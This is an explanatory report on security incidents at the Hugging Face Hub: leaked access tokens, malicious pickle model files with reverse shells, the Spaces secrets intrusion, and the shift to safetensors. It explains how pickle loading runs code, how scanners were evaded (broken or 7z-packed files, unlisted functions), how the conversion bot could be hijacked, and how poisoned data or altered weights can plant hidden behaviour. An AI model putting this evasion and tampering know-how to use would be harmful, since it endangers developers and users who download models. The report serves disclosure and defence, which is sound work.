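# Security incidents on the Hugging Face Hub, December 2023 to June 2024

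## The Hub in late 2023, and how a model file can run code

The Hugging Face Hub is a public website, run by the company Hugging Face, for sharing AI models, the datasets that developers train them on, and small applications that use the models. The Hub had four security incidents between December 2023 and June 2024. Three outside security companies reported, in turn, access tokens exposed in public code, model files containing malicious code, and weak separation between customers on Hugging Face's servers. An access token is a string of characters that lets anyone who has it act on the Hub as the account that created it. Hugging Face then disclosed that an intruder might have read keys and passwords that users had stored with their applications.

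Leaked passwords and poorly separated servers are old problems on the web, but the problem with model files is more particular to AI. A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, so it is not obvious how it could take over a computer.

### What people did on the Hub

Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reported that the Hub had more than 500,000 models and 250,000 datasets in December 2023. These figures came from Hugging Face, and BNN Bloomberg had published them that August. An undated notice from the PyTorch Foundation, which supports a widely used AI software library, lists 250,000 public models and 50,000 public datasets, so the larger figures may include private ones. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported more than 3 million models and 18 million users when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93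 billion.

Each model, dataset or application on the Hub has its own repository, a folder that keeps a history of its versions. In a model's repository, the biggest files hold the weights, the numbers set by training. Software uses smaller files to assemble and run the model. Anyone could open an account, upload public or private repositories, and download other people's public ones for free.

A visitor could also try many models without downloading anything, by typing into a box on the model's page. The box used a service called the Inference API (inference means running a trained model to get an output). Customers who needed a model for production could use Inference Endpoints, which ran it on dedicated machines. A third service, Spaces, hosted whole applications, usually demos. Wiz, a cloud-security company, pointed out that all three services ran users' own models or code on machines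 that Hugging Face managed.

Programs could use the Hub as easily as people could. Hugging Face's Python libraries, the best known of which was Transformers, let a program fetch a model by name with a line or two of code. A program that had an access token with the right permissions could create a repository, change its files or delete it with a similar line.

An application that requests an organization's model by name normally receives whatever files the repository holds at that moment, so it relies on whoever controls the repository. Somebody who takes over the repository can replace the weights file and leave the name, description and reputation unchanged. Every machine that later fetches the current version gets the altered file, including machines that do so automatically when an application starts on a new server. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims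 through a component they download and trust. Lanyado had this kind of attack in mind when warning that control of organizations with millions of downloads could affect millions of users.

That figure is best read as an upper limit. One person or automated system can account for many downloads, a machine that already has a copy may not download another, and a careful developer can request a fixed version. Authors can also sign their changes with a cryptographic key. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a signature guarantees where a file came from, but not that the file is safe.

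### How loading a pickle runs code

In a computer's memory, a trained model is a collection of named tables of numbers, plus any other objects its author's program has attached to them. To share the model, the author converts all this into a sequence of bytes in a file, and the recipient converts the bytes back into objects. Python, the language used for most AI work, has a built-in tool called pickle that does both.

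Some formats for this purpose hold only data. JSON, a common text format, can represent only a few basic types by default, and reading an untrusted JSON file does not by itself allow the file to run code. Python's *pickle* documentation contrasts pickle with JSON on these points and opens with a warning: "Only unpickle data you trust." Pickle can save far more kinds of objects, including types that a programmer has defined, by storing instructions for rebuilding them. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the contents of a pickle file as bytecode, which is a series of short coded instructions that a small virtual machine inside Python carries out one at a time.

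Simple data needs only routine instructions. Hugging Face gives the example of a file that holds one sentence of text. It has five instructions: record the format version, record how much data follows, put the sentence on the stack (where the virtual machine keeps the values it is working on), save the sentence in case a later instruction needs it, and stop. Whatever is on top of the stack at the end is the loaded object.

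Rebuilding more complicated objects requires functions and classes, but pickle does not save their code. It saves only their names and the names of the modules (units of Python code) that contain them. When the file is loaded, an instruction called GLOBAL, or STACK_GLOBAL in newer versions, makes Python import the module and find the function. Another instruction, REDUCE, takes that function and its arguments from the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. In a harmless file, the result is a rebuilt object. Python rebuilds a table of weights, for example, by calling a PyTorch function named in the file. The file also supplies the arguments, which include the table's dimensions and the location of its numbers.

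Nothing in this procedure checks that the function rebuilds anything. By default Python imports whatever function the file names, and calls it.

A harmless program makes the point. A Python class can have a special method, `__reduce__`, with which its programmer specifies how to rebuild objects of that class. In its usual form the method returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Here it returns Python's ordinary `print` function and a line of text:

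```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This line ran during loading.",))

saved = pickle.dumps(Greeting())   # turn the object into bytes
pickle.loads(saved)                # turn the bytes back into an object
```

When Python saves the object, it calls `__reduce__` and writes down the answer. The resulting bytes do not mention the class `Greeting` at all. Leaving out some bookkeeping, they amount to this:

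1. Find the function `print` in Python's built-in module and put it on the stack.
2. Put the line of text on the stack, packed as a set of arguments.
3. Call the function with those arguments.
4. Stop, and hand back the result.

When the last line of the program loads the bytes, Python follows the four steps and prints the sentence, even though that line is only meant to load an object. The resulting object is Python's empty value, because `print` returns nothing. A colleague who loaded the saved bytes would see the sentence too, even on a computer that has never had a class called `Greeting`.

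If the first step names a different function, loading the file calls that function instead. Python's documentation includes a one-line pickle that passes a command to the operating system. The command only prints a greeting, but a harmful command would run the same way. Because a pickle stores functions only by name, an attacker cannot put a newly written function into it. Hugging Face explains that this gives little protection, because Python has built-in functions that run text as code, and a pickle can hold any amount of text.

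The code runs while the file loads, before the user queries the model, so testing the model's answers first does not prevent an attack. An attacker can also add such code to a working model, and it will still load and answer as before. In a demonstration by Hugging Face, a doctored file printed a taunt and then returned the expected data.

The code has the permissions of the program that loaded the file, so what it can do depends on where it runs. On a researcher's own computer, it can usually reach documents, stored passwords and the network. Trail of Bits notes that the attacker does not know what sort of machine the code will run on, and that a firewall, restricted permissions or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs) can keep it from doing serious harm.

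### Why PyTorch files carried the same risk

Pickle was the default format for saving weights in PyTorch, the library in which many researchers build and train models, though few people who download a model think of loading it as unpickling a file. Modern PyTorch files are usually archives that hold the raw numbers in separate pieces, along with a pickle that contains instructions for assembling them. `torch.load`, the function that opens the file, follows those instructions, and Transformers commonly called it on the user's behalf. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, by the software company JFrog, describes an uploaded model whose hostile code had apparently got into the PyTorch file through the `__reduce__` method, as in the example above.

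PyTorch now has a restricted "weights-only" loader, though *SafePickle* (2026) reports that it rejects about 15% of files on Hugging Face. In 2023, `torch.load` still fully unpickled files by default.

JFrog noted that, like pickle files, models saved with Keras, a library in Google's TensorFlow, can contain code, in a component called a Lambda layer. Transformers avoided that problem by loading only the weights from TensorFlow files. Datasets can be dangerous too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that began when a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers.

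### Defences already in place

Hugging Face knew about pickle's dangers well before the incidents. By the end of 2023 it had three automatic checks and an alternative file format:

- Malware scanning runs an antivirus program over every file at each upload and, as Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains, warns users if any file is unsafe.
- Pickle scanning lists the functions that a pickle file would import, without loading the file, and highlights any that look suspicious.
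- Secrets scanning looks for tokens and passwords that authors have left in their files; in the current version, which Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* describes, the owner gets an email when a discovered secret still works.
- Safetensors is a file format that stores only a model's numbers and their layout, with no code to run on loading.

Hugging Face had a separate check for pickle files because its antivirus program did not cover pickle attacks. It told users that this check was "not 100% foolproof". The check only labelled files, so anyone could still download one that it had marked unsafe. In an April 2024 post, Hugging Face said it had deliberately chosen this middle course between banning pickle and ignoring the risk because AI developers still used the format heavily, often for low-risk work.

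### The four incidents

The three outside reports came from companies that sell security products. Lanyado worked for Lasso Security, which The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure* describes as a start-up specialising in cybersecurity for language models. JFrog ended its report by recommending its own product, Artifactory, for blocking malicious models. Wiz sells cloud security, and Hugging Face was already using its products when the two companies published their accounts.

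Lasso, Wiz and JFrog all had a reason to make the danger sound large, and some of their language ("The gravity of the situation cannot be overstated") should not be taken at face value. The main findings of Lasso and Wiz are better supported, because Hugging Face confirmed them against its own interest. It told TechTarget, for the article *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*, that it had invalidated all the tokens Lasso detected. In its April post, it acknowledged that Wiz had run arbitrary code on its systems and exposed shortcomings in its sandboxes. JFrog's count of about 100 malicious models depends on JFrog's own judgement of which files were harmful.

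The public evidence for the intrusion is mainly Hugging Face's own disclosure. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* quotes it at length, but TechTarget could not establish how many users the intruder had affected. BTW Media dates the disclosure to Friday, 31 May 2024, and much of the press coverage followed in June. The date of Wiz's report comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*.

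| Date | Who reported it | What they reported | Kind of incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2023 | Lanyado, for Lasso Security | 1,681 working access tokens in public code | Exposure found by researchers |
| February 2024 | JFrog | About 100 models with harmful code, at least one of which gave a remote attacker control of the victim's machine | Hostile uploads, some possibly by researchers |
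| 4 April 2024 | Wiz, working with Hugging Face | Ways to reach other customers' models and applications on shared servers | Researchers' demonstration |
| 31 May 2024 | Hugging Face | Unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored with their Spaces | Actual intrusion |

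## Leaked access tokens and the Spaces intrusion

The first and last of the four incidents involved access tokens. In December 2023, the exposed tokens were in public code, where their owners had left them. In May 2024, an intruder may have read tokens that users had stored with Hugging Face for safekeeping.

### How a token gets out

A program that acts on the Hub through a user's account sends that user's access token with each request. Anyone who has a copy of the token can use it in the same way until someone revokes it.

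Many tokens leak because developers paste them into code, often as the quickest way to make a script download a private model. They later publish the script on the Hub or the code-sharing site GitHub, forgetting that the token is in it. Hugging Face describes this habit, known as hard-coding, as the most common way people expose their secrets. Deleting the token later does not remove it from earlier versions of the file, which the repository keeps. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, has a page titled *Hugging Face user access token* that gives a rate of 114 such tokens per million commits (saved changes to code).

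The usual advice is to keep the token out of the code and have the program read it from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to the program when it starts. Spaces secrets work this way. The user enters the token in the Space's settings and the code refers to it by name, so other people can read or copy the code without learning the token.

The harm a leaked token can cause depends on its permissions. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a read token lets its holder download every repository that the owner can read, including private ones in any organization the owner belongs to. A write token also lets the holder change whatever the owner can change. Neither type is limited to a single project. Suppose a developer who can edit an employer's models creates a write token to update a small demo. Anyone who finds the token in the demo's code can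 edit the employer's models too. If the developer can only read the employer's repositories, the finder can only read them too.

A fine-grained token avoids this by covering only named repositories and actions, but Hugging Face did not make it the default until 2024.

### Lasso's search

In November 2023, Lanyado and colleagues at Lasso Security searched GitHub and the Hub for Hugging Face access tokens, which are easy to identify because they start with a fixed prefix. GitHub reported about 2,400 matches but showed only the first 100, so the researchers ran many narrower searches, each adding two characters to the prefix. The Hub's search did not accept patterns and returned near misses along with true matches, so the team had to adjust its method and scan again.

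Because a string that looks like a token may no longer work, the researchers sent each one to a Hub function called "whoami", which identifies a token's owner. For a working token, the reply included the owner's name and email address, the token's permissions, and the owner's organizations and role in each. The researchers used these replies to list the models and datasets that each token could reach.

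| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,681 | Working tokens |
| 723 | Organizations whose accounts the tokens could reach |
| 655 | Users' tokens with write permission |
| 77 | Tokens, among those 655, with write access to organizations |
| 14 | Datasets open to changes, with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month |
| Over 10,000 | Private models within reach |

The organizations included Microsoft, Google, VMware and Hugging Face itself. Lanyado also reported full read and write access to the accounts behind three well-known families of open language models: Meta's Llama 2, BLOOM from the BigScience research workshop, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. To demonstrate this access, the team searched Meta's Llama account for a model called "test", found none, and created a repository with that name.

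The test showed that an outsider with a leaked token could publish under Meta's name. Lasso did not replace Llama's weights, which could have harmed real users. The claim that it could have replaced them is based on the permissions it found. The study also does not show whether anyone else had used the tokens, because "whoami" reports a token's permissions but not its past use.

An attacker with write access could have replaced a model's weights with a pickle file containing malicious code, though EleutherAI has argued that the safetensors format limits the harm of a leaked token. The attacker could also have altered the 14 datasets to change the behaviour of models that other people later trained on them, a technique known as data poisoning. Stealing a private model required only read permission.

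Press reports made the results sound worse. Slashdot's *Exposed Hugging Face API Tokens Offered Full Access To Meta's Llama 2* quotes The Register, a technology news site, as reporting write permission in the "vast majority" of cases, but only 655 of the 1,681 tokens had it, or 39%. Lanyado may have caused the error by listing the 655 tokens directly after the 723 organizations, as though one were a share of the other. TechTarget attributed the 655 tokens to organizations, but they belonged to individual users.

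The most important figure for a supply-chain attack on a large organization is 77, or under 5% of the tokens. Lanyado's sentence reads more naturally as a count of tokens, though The Register took it as a count of organizations. The number of organizations could be higher or lower, because one token may give access to several accounts and several tokens may give access to the same one.

### Organization tokens that still worked

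Lasso had also searched for organization tokens, an older kind that belonged to an organization rather than to one person. Hugging Face had deprecated them, and its Python library rejected them at login.

But the library runs on the user's computer, where the user can edit it. Lanyado made small changes to the login function so that it let the token through, and found that the Hub's servers still accepted the token for reading, though no longer for writing. The team used a leaked organization token to download one of Microsoft's private models.

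Only the server can disable an old token, because a check in software that an attacker controls can do no more than discourage honest users from using it. After Lasso reported the flaw, Hugging Face also disabled the tokens' read access.

### Whose job it was to stop the leaks

Lasso warned the owners. Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware were among those that revoked their tokens and removed them from public code the same day. Hugging Face said it had invalidated every token Lasso detected.

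Hugging Face told TechTarget that the tokens were exposed because users had posted them on the Hub, GitHub and other sites, and it advised people not to do this. It also said it was giving enterprise customers finer control over permissions and working with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public repositories.

Lanyado thought the platform shared the responsibility and argued that Hugging Face should constantly scan for tokens in public places, then either revoke them or warn their owners. GitHub already revoked its own tokens when somebody uploaded them to a public repository.

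Hugging Face was right about where the leaks came from, but general advice doesn't much help someone who has forgotten that an old script contains a token. Lasso had found the tokens with ordinary search functions. Hugging Face was better placed to do the same because it issued the tokens and could cancel them without waiting for their owners. However, automatic revocation breaks any application still using the token, and the application's owner may not know why.

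### The intrusion of May 2024

The next incident affected users who had followed the usual advice and kept their tokens out of their code. On Friday 31 May 2024, Hugging Face announced that earlier that week it had detected unauthorized access to its Spaces platform, "specifically related to Spaces secrets". In the notice, which Heimdal Security reproduced, Hugging Face said it had "suspicions" that someone could have accessed some of the secrets.

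Hugging Face had detected an intrusion but only suspected that the intruder had read secrets. The headline of Kovacs's article, *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*, presents the exposure as fact, but Kovacs writes in the text that the intrusion "may have" exposed them.

Hugging Face revoked some of its own access tokens among the secrets and emailed the users concerned. But a Spaces secret can also be a database password or a key to another company's service, and Hugging Face could not cancel those. In its notice, the company advised users to replace any key or token. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities.

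The first reports gave neither the cause of the intrusion nor the number of victims. SC Magazine asked the company about both but got no immediate answer, and ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* described the number of affected users and applications as unconfirmed. Hugging Face does not appear to have published this information since. In July 2026, BTW Media reported that there was still no public information on how the intruder got in or how many Spaces and users were affected.

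Many Spaces use Gradio, a Python library for building web interfaces to models. In December 2023, researchers reported flaws in Gradio that let outsiders read files on the machine running the application. Such flaws could expose a Space's secrets because they are stored in the running program's environment, which Linux makes readable as a file. No published evidence links the Gradio flaws to the May intrusion.

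A Trail of Bits security audit of Gradio also found file leaks through the library's components, which it rated high severity. Its less severe findings included a secret for the messaging service Slack in one of Hugging Face's public code repositories.

### What Hugging Face changed

The notice listed several changes that Hugging Face had made within days. The company had removed organization tokens, and said this made activity easier to trace and audit. When several people share such a token, a record of its use does not show which of them acted.

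Hugging Face also introduced a key management service for Spaces secrets. Such a service keeps encryption keys separate from the data they protect, so an intruder who copies only the stored secrets cannot read them. Software that needs a secret must send a decryption request to the service, which can check and record the request. However, an application needs its secrets in readable form while it runs, so the encryption does not protect them from someone who can read the environment of a running Space, as the Gradio flaws could allow.

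Hugging Face recommended that users switch to fine-grained tokens, by then the default for new tokens. These reduce the damage from a leak but do not prevent one. Hugging Face gives the example of a company's application that needs one gated model, which people must request permission to use. A member of the company can get permission and create a token that can read only that model. If the token leaks, it cannot be used to read the company's private models.

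Hugging Face also said it had improved its ability to find and invalidate leaked tokens, which was close to what Lanyado had asked for six months earlier.

### Old tokens and new leaks

According to the notice, as quoted by Kovacs, Hugging Face also planned to deprecate the older read and write tokens completely "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the older ones did. Two months later, Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) still called the older tokens "standard", and users could still create them in August 2026.

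Organizations also accept read and write tokens by default. According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, administrators can refuse these tokens, or require approval for each fine-grained one, but only on the paid Team and Enterprise plans. A fine-grained token can also grant broad access. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lists a preset called "Full Access", so a token's type alone does not show how much a leak would expose.

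Many developers publish models through automated systems that test and release their code. These systems used to need a stored, long-lived token. Since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, they can instead prove their identity to the Hub at the start of each run and receive a token that soon expires. The same month, Enterprise organizations gained service accounts, which belong to the organization but can use only fine-grained tokens. These accounts serve many of the purposes that organization tokens once did, with narrower permissions.

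Hugging Face automatically revokes only some leaked tokens. Leon's *TruffleHog Partners With Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets* describes how the Hub's secrets scanning came to use TruffleHog, a program from Truffle Security. Users who received a warning email still had to revoke the leaked secret themselves. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports that by 2026 Hugging Face automatically revoked its own tokens when they appeared in an Enterprise organization's public repositories or storage. Other users still got only the email, which they could turn off.

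Anyone who finds a leaked token can now cancel it through a Hugging Face service, without any rights over the account. Hugging Face invalidates the token at once and emails its owner. The service gives the same reply whether or not the token exists, so a thief cannot use it to check which stolen tokens are real. With this service, Lasso could have cancelled all 1,681 tokens without first tracing their owners.

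Tokens have continued to leak. Tenable (2025), a security company, found a privileged access token in the code of LLaVA-NeXT, an open-source project for models that work with images and text. An attacker could have used it to tamper with the repositories of three organizations on the Hub. Tenable asked the project for a security contact in April and May 2025, then proposed a change to its public code to try to get the maintainers' attention. The problem was still not fixed when Tenable published its warning, and the company advised people to treat the three organizations' models as untrusted.

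The security company Aikido (2026) reported that Hugging Face's own Python client for the Hub saved tokens in files that other users of the same computer could often read. Version 1.16.0 fixed the problem. In July 2026, an intruder on Hugging Face's servers reached credentials, among other things.

The largest recent count comes from Truffle Security, which sells secret-scanning services. In 2026 Ayrey and colleagues scanned the Hub's public datasets, about 815,000 repositories, though the scan finished cleanly on only about 670,000. They found 221,303 working credentials for various services, including 787 Hugging Face tokens. Of those tokens, 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organization. These numbers do not show whether leaks have become rarer since 2023, because Lasso's search that year also covered GitHub and did not go through the contents of every dataset.

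Only 63 of the Hugging Face tokens were in datasets that belonged to the tokens' owners. About 700 were in other people's datasets, copied from public code and web pages. The upload scan's email may not reach the owners of those tokens, because it goes to the person who published the dataset. Revoking a token makes every copy useless, whereas deleting it from one dataset may leave copies in others, since 44% of all the credentials in the scan appeared in more than one dataset.

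## Malicious models, scanning and the move to safetensors

Anyone can open an account on the Hub and upload a malicious model, so an attacker does not need a stolen token. In February 2024, JFrog reported that its scans of new uploads, run several times a day, had found about 100 models with harmful code.

*Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that about 95% of the models were in PyTorch format and the rest used Keras. About 20% opened a reverse shell, which gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine. About half could hijack "objects on users' devices", a category the article does not explain.

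### The goober2 model

JFrog's main example was goober2, a PyTorch model from a new user called baller423. When someone loaded the model, code in the file connected to a fixed internet address and ran any commands sent back. In this technique, called a reverse shell, the victim's machine starts the connection, which helps the attacker because firewalls often block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

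The address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network, and JFrog took this as a possible sign that researchers were responsible. But an intruder who controlled a machine on the network could also have used the address. The DeepLearning.AI article traces many of the flagged models to KREONET, but JFrog linked only goober2 to the network.

Soon after goober2 disappeared from the Hub, JFrog found the same code in other models. In one of them, baller13 from the account star23, only the address and port were different, and they led to a machine in a data centre. The model's page carried a warning not to download it. JFrog thought researchers might be responsible, but objected that researchers should not publish working attack code, especially code that connects to a real address.

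Hugging Face blocked another star23 model after several complaints from users that it was dangerous. JFrog inferred from the complaints that these users were victims, though they could have noticed the code without running it.

To find out what the attacker wanted, JFrog set up a decoy computer with fake credentials and the kind of programs a data scientist uses. The decoy connected to the attacker's server, but the attacker sent no commands before the connection ended a day later. The attacker may have been a researcher who only wanted to prove that the method worked, or may have recognised the decoy.

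### How many of the models were dangerous

JFrog said that all of the roughly 100 models it counted had "real, harmful payloads" and that it had excluded false positives. That is hard to reconcile with its statement later in the report that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug-bounty hunters (people who look for security flaws in return for rewards) to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes. One such model just opened the calculator on a Mac.

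Both statements could be true if the second covered a larger group of models, including harmless ones that JFrog left out of its count, but JFrog did not say so. Its examples do not resolve the question either. The report discusses six models by name: goober2, two from star23, two harmless demonstrations, and one that JFrog uploaded to test the Hub's scanner.

The reverse shells are the clearest danger, and at 20% of 100 models there would be about 20 of them. Researchers may have made some of these too, but a working reverse shell endangers anyone who loads the model, whatever its author intended.

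### Why scanners miss harmful files

The Hub scans pickle files with PickleScan, an open-source program that Hugging Face developed with Microsoft. PickleScan checks function names against a list, so it can miss harmful functions that are not on the list. JFrog's test model ran code through a standard Python module that the scanner did not flag, and the model's page showed no warning. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) reported a similar test, in which another undetected file could replace the expected model with one that an attacker controlled.

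A longer list would catch more files, but some attacks do not depend on gaps in the list. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the scanner ModelScan on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for research. It missed nine. Five called functions that were not on its list. Three loaded their harmful part from elsewhere at run time, so ModelScan never scanned it. The last had an early end marker, where ModelScan stopped reading.

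A file can also avoid naming the harmful function. Python has a table that lets pickle files refer to functions by number, and a malicious file can change an entry in this table before using it. Qin, Li and colleagues built two such files in *DITTO* (2026). ModelScan missed both, and PickleScan flagged them only because it did not recognise the module that manages the table.

Other failures happen because a scanner reads a file differently from the software that loads it. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about two models that contained reverse shells but that the Hub had not marked unsafe. Their files used 7z compression instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which is probably why PickleScan missed them. The 7z format also stopped PyTorch's normal loading function from opening them, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way.

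The pickle data inside was also broken. Python runs pickle instructions in order, so the malicious code at the start ran before Python reached the broken part. But PickleScan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions. When ReversingLabs added one wrong byte near the end of a test file, PickleScan reported an error but no dangerous function, and the code still ran.

Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reports that, judging by screenshots, the models had been on the Hub for more than eight months. One was called ballr7, a name similar to those of the models JFrog had found a year earlier. ReversingLabs thought that both models looked like tests of a new technique.

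Differences in how programs read files were still a problem in 2026. Qin and colleagues tested the scanners PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling on seven files whose packaging exploited such differences. None of the scanners could read any of the files.

### False alarms

Scanners also flag harmless files, because a function's name does not show what the file uses it for. Qin and colleagues examined 21 files that the Hub had labelled "unsafe", from popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. All 21 were harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, and rebuilt the model using `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name and is also useful to attackers.

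In the same study, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it could read, or 25%. The rate for the whole Hub may differ, because most of these files came from a group for which the Hub had no valid scan result.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines how a file uses each function. It follows the file's instructions without running the risky ones, then uses a language model to check whether the relevant steps are part of normal loading. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

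### Why Hugging Face warned without blocking

False alarms are a good reason not to block every flagged file. One of the 21 harmless files had about 600,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face, however, gave a different reason in its April 2024 post. It said it had chosen "for now" to neither ban pickle nor ignore the risk, because developers found the format more familiar and easier to use than the secure alternative.

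Hugging Face called the policy a burden on its engineers, who had to write warnings, build scanners and isolate the parts of its systems that ran models. It also complained that large technology and security companies had done little to help. In the post, it warned that pickle "may be unsupported in the near future", but the Hub still accepted new pickle files in 2026.

Hugging Face has since added other companies' scanners. In 2025 it began showing results from JFrog's scanner, which reconstructs the code in a file and traces what it does with data. SecurityBrief's *JFrog & Hugging Face join forces to secure AI models* repeats JFrog's claim that the method eliminated over 96% of false positives and found 25 malicious models that other scanners had missed.

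Results from VirusTotal (2025), which combines many malware scanners, followed that October. Several scanners are more likely than one to catch a bad file only if they make different mistakes. VirusTotal said it was adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan, so its results would also include their mistakes.

### How safetensors works

Safetensors files have no place for code that runs on loading, so no one has to judge whether such code is safe. In *Import AI 331*, Clark quotes EleutherAI as saying that security experts knew the dangers of pickle well, but many people in machine learning did not.

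A safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists the number type, shape and position in the data of each tensor (a table of numbers with any number of dimensions). The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers.

Suppose a model consists of one table called "weights", with two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the table takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The header would be:

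```json
{"weights":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

This text is 63 bytes long, so without padding the file is 8 + 63 + 24 = 95 bytes. To load it, a program reads the number 63 from the first eight bytes, then reads 63 bytes of header. According to the header, the table starts at byte 0 of the data and ends just before byte 24. The program checks that this length matches the shape and number type, and would reject the file if the header gave the end as 20. It then reads six numbers and arranges them in two rows of three.

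A safetensors header has no instruction for calling a function. If an attacker writes a function's name in the header, the program loading the file treats it as the name of a tensor.

### The audit and the conversion bot

The safetensors format has no instructions for running code, but the software that reads it could have bugs. In March 2023 EleutherAI hired Trail of Bits to look for them, in a joint effort with Hugging Face and Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reported ten problems, none of high severity.

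One medium-severity problem was that the library accepted extra data after the last table. An attacker could use this to make a file that one program read as a safetensors model and another read as a different model in Keras format. The auditors demonstrated the technique with their own report, which was both a PDF and a ZIP archive. Hugging Face changed the library to reject such files. The auditors counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. In the remaining, minor case, Hugging Face had to keep allowing empty tables because other libraries produced them.

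Only one finding involved running code, and it concerned the script that converted PyTorch files to safetensors. The script first had to open the old file using PyTorch's unrestricted loading function. The auditors warned that a malicious model could run code on the Hub during conversion. They recommended adding a warning in the short term, and restricting loading or removing the script in the long term. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, and the auditors marked the problem as resolved.

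But a warning could not protect an automated service that ran the same script. On 21 February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer published *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, about a Space where visitors could enter the name of any public repository to have its model converted. An official account called SFconvertbot then sent the converted model to the repository's owner as a proposed change.

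HiddenLayer submitted a malicious PyTorch model to the conversion service and showed that the model's code ran there and could contact an outside server. The bot's access token was in the same environment, so an attacker could have stolen it and posed as the bot to propose changes to any repository. HiddenLayer said it did not leak the token. In a separate test on its own Space, it found that changes to a running program remained after a visitor reloaded the page. An attacker might therefore have been able to tamper with other people's models as the service converted them.

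Owners still had to accept each proposed change, but they had good reason to trust an official security bot. Microsoft and Google had both accepted its changes. One of the Google models had 3.8 million downloads in a month, though HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in it.

### How far developers have moved away from pickle

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at Hub repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle file, and 21% had models only in pickle format. Owners often keep the old pickle file after converting a model. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion downloads a month, but this figure does not show which version people loaded.

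Newer repositories use pickle much less. Qin and colleagues found it in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026, or 9.3%. The earlier figure of 45% included old repositories, so the difference does not measure how quickly pickle is disappearing. Some of the new pickle files came from large organizations such as OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has made the remaining pickle files safer to load by using its weights-only loader by default. This loader allows only a short list of functions, so an attacker cannot get past it simply by finding a function that nobody thought to forbid. But it rejects harmless models that need other functions, so some libraries turn the restriction off. Kellas and colleagues give the example of Flair, a language-processing library.

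They built PickleBall, a loader that works out a separate list of allowed functions for each library from the library's code. They compared it with PyTorch's loader and two scanners:

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models rejected or flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file and watches for a few risky actions | 40 | 0 |
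| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Allows one fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allows a different list for each library | 0 | 51 |

### What safetensors does not prevent

Safetensors blocks only one of the attacks that a leaked token makes possible. If a program accepts only safetensors files, an attacker with write access cannot use the weights file to run code on the user's machine. But the attacker can still upload a pickle file to the same repository, so a program that accepts both formats remains at risk.

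The thief can also alter the model's weights. The safetensors file is still valid, and the model may behave normally except in cases that the thief has chosen. HiddenLayer gives the example of a facial-recognition model that lets a particular person through. An owner who looks at the file cannot easily see the change, because only the values in a very long list of numbers are different.

Many repositories also contain scripts, which can run code whatever format the weights are in. A fake OpenAI repository used such a script in May 2026. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository copied almost all of the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model, and the main difference was that it told users to download the repository and run a script.

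The script printed fake training output to look genuine, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, where the attacker could change it without editing the repository. On Windows, the attack installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed silently.

The repository reached first place on the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories from another account. Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

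Attackers have also used the Hub simply to store malware. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* describes malicious Android apps whose files were in Hub datasets around the end of 2025. Hugging Face removed them after the security firm Bitdefender reported them.

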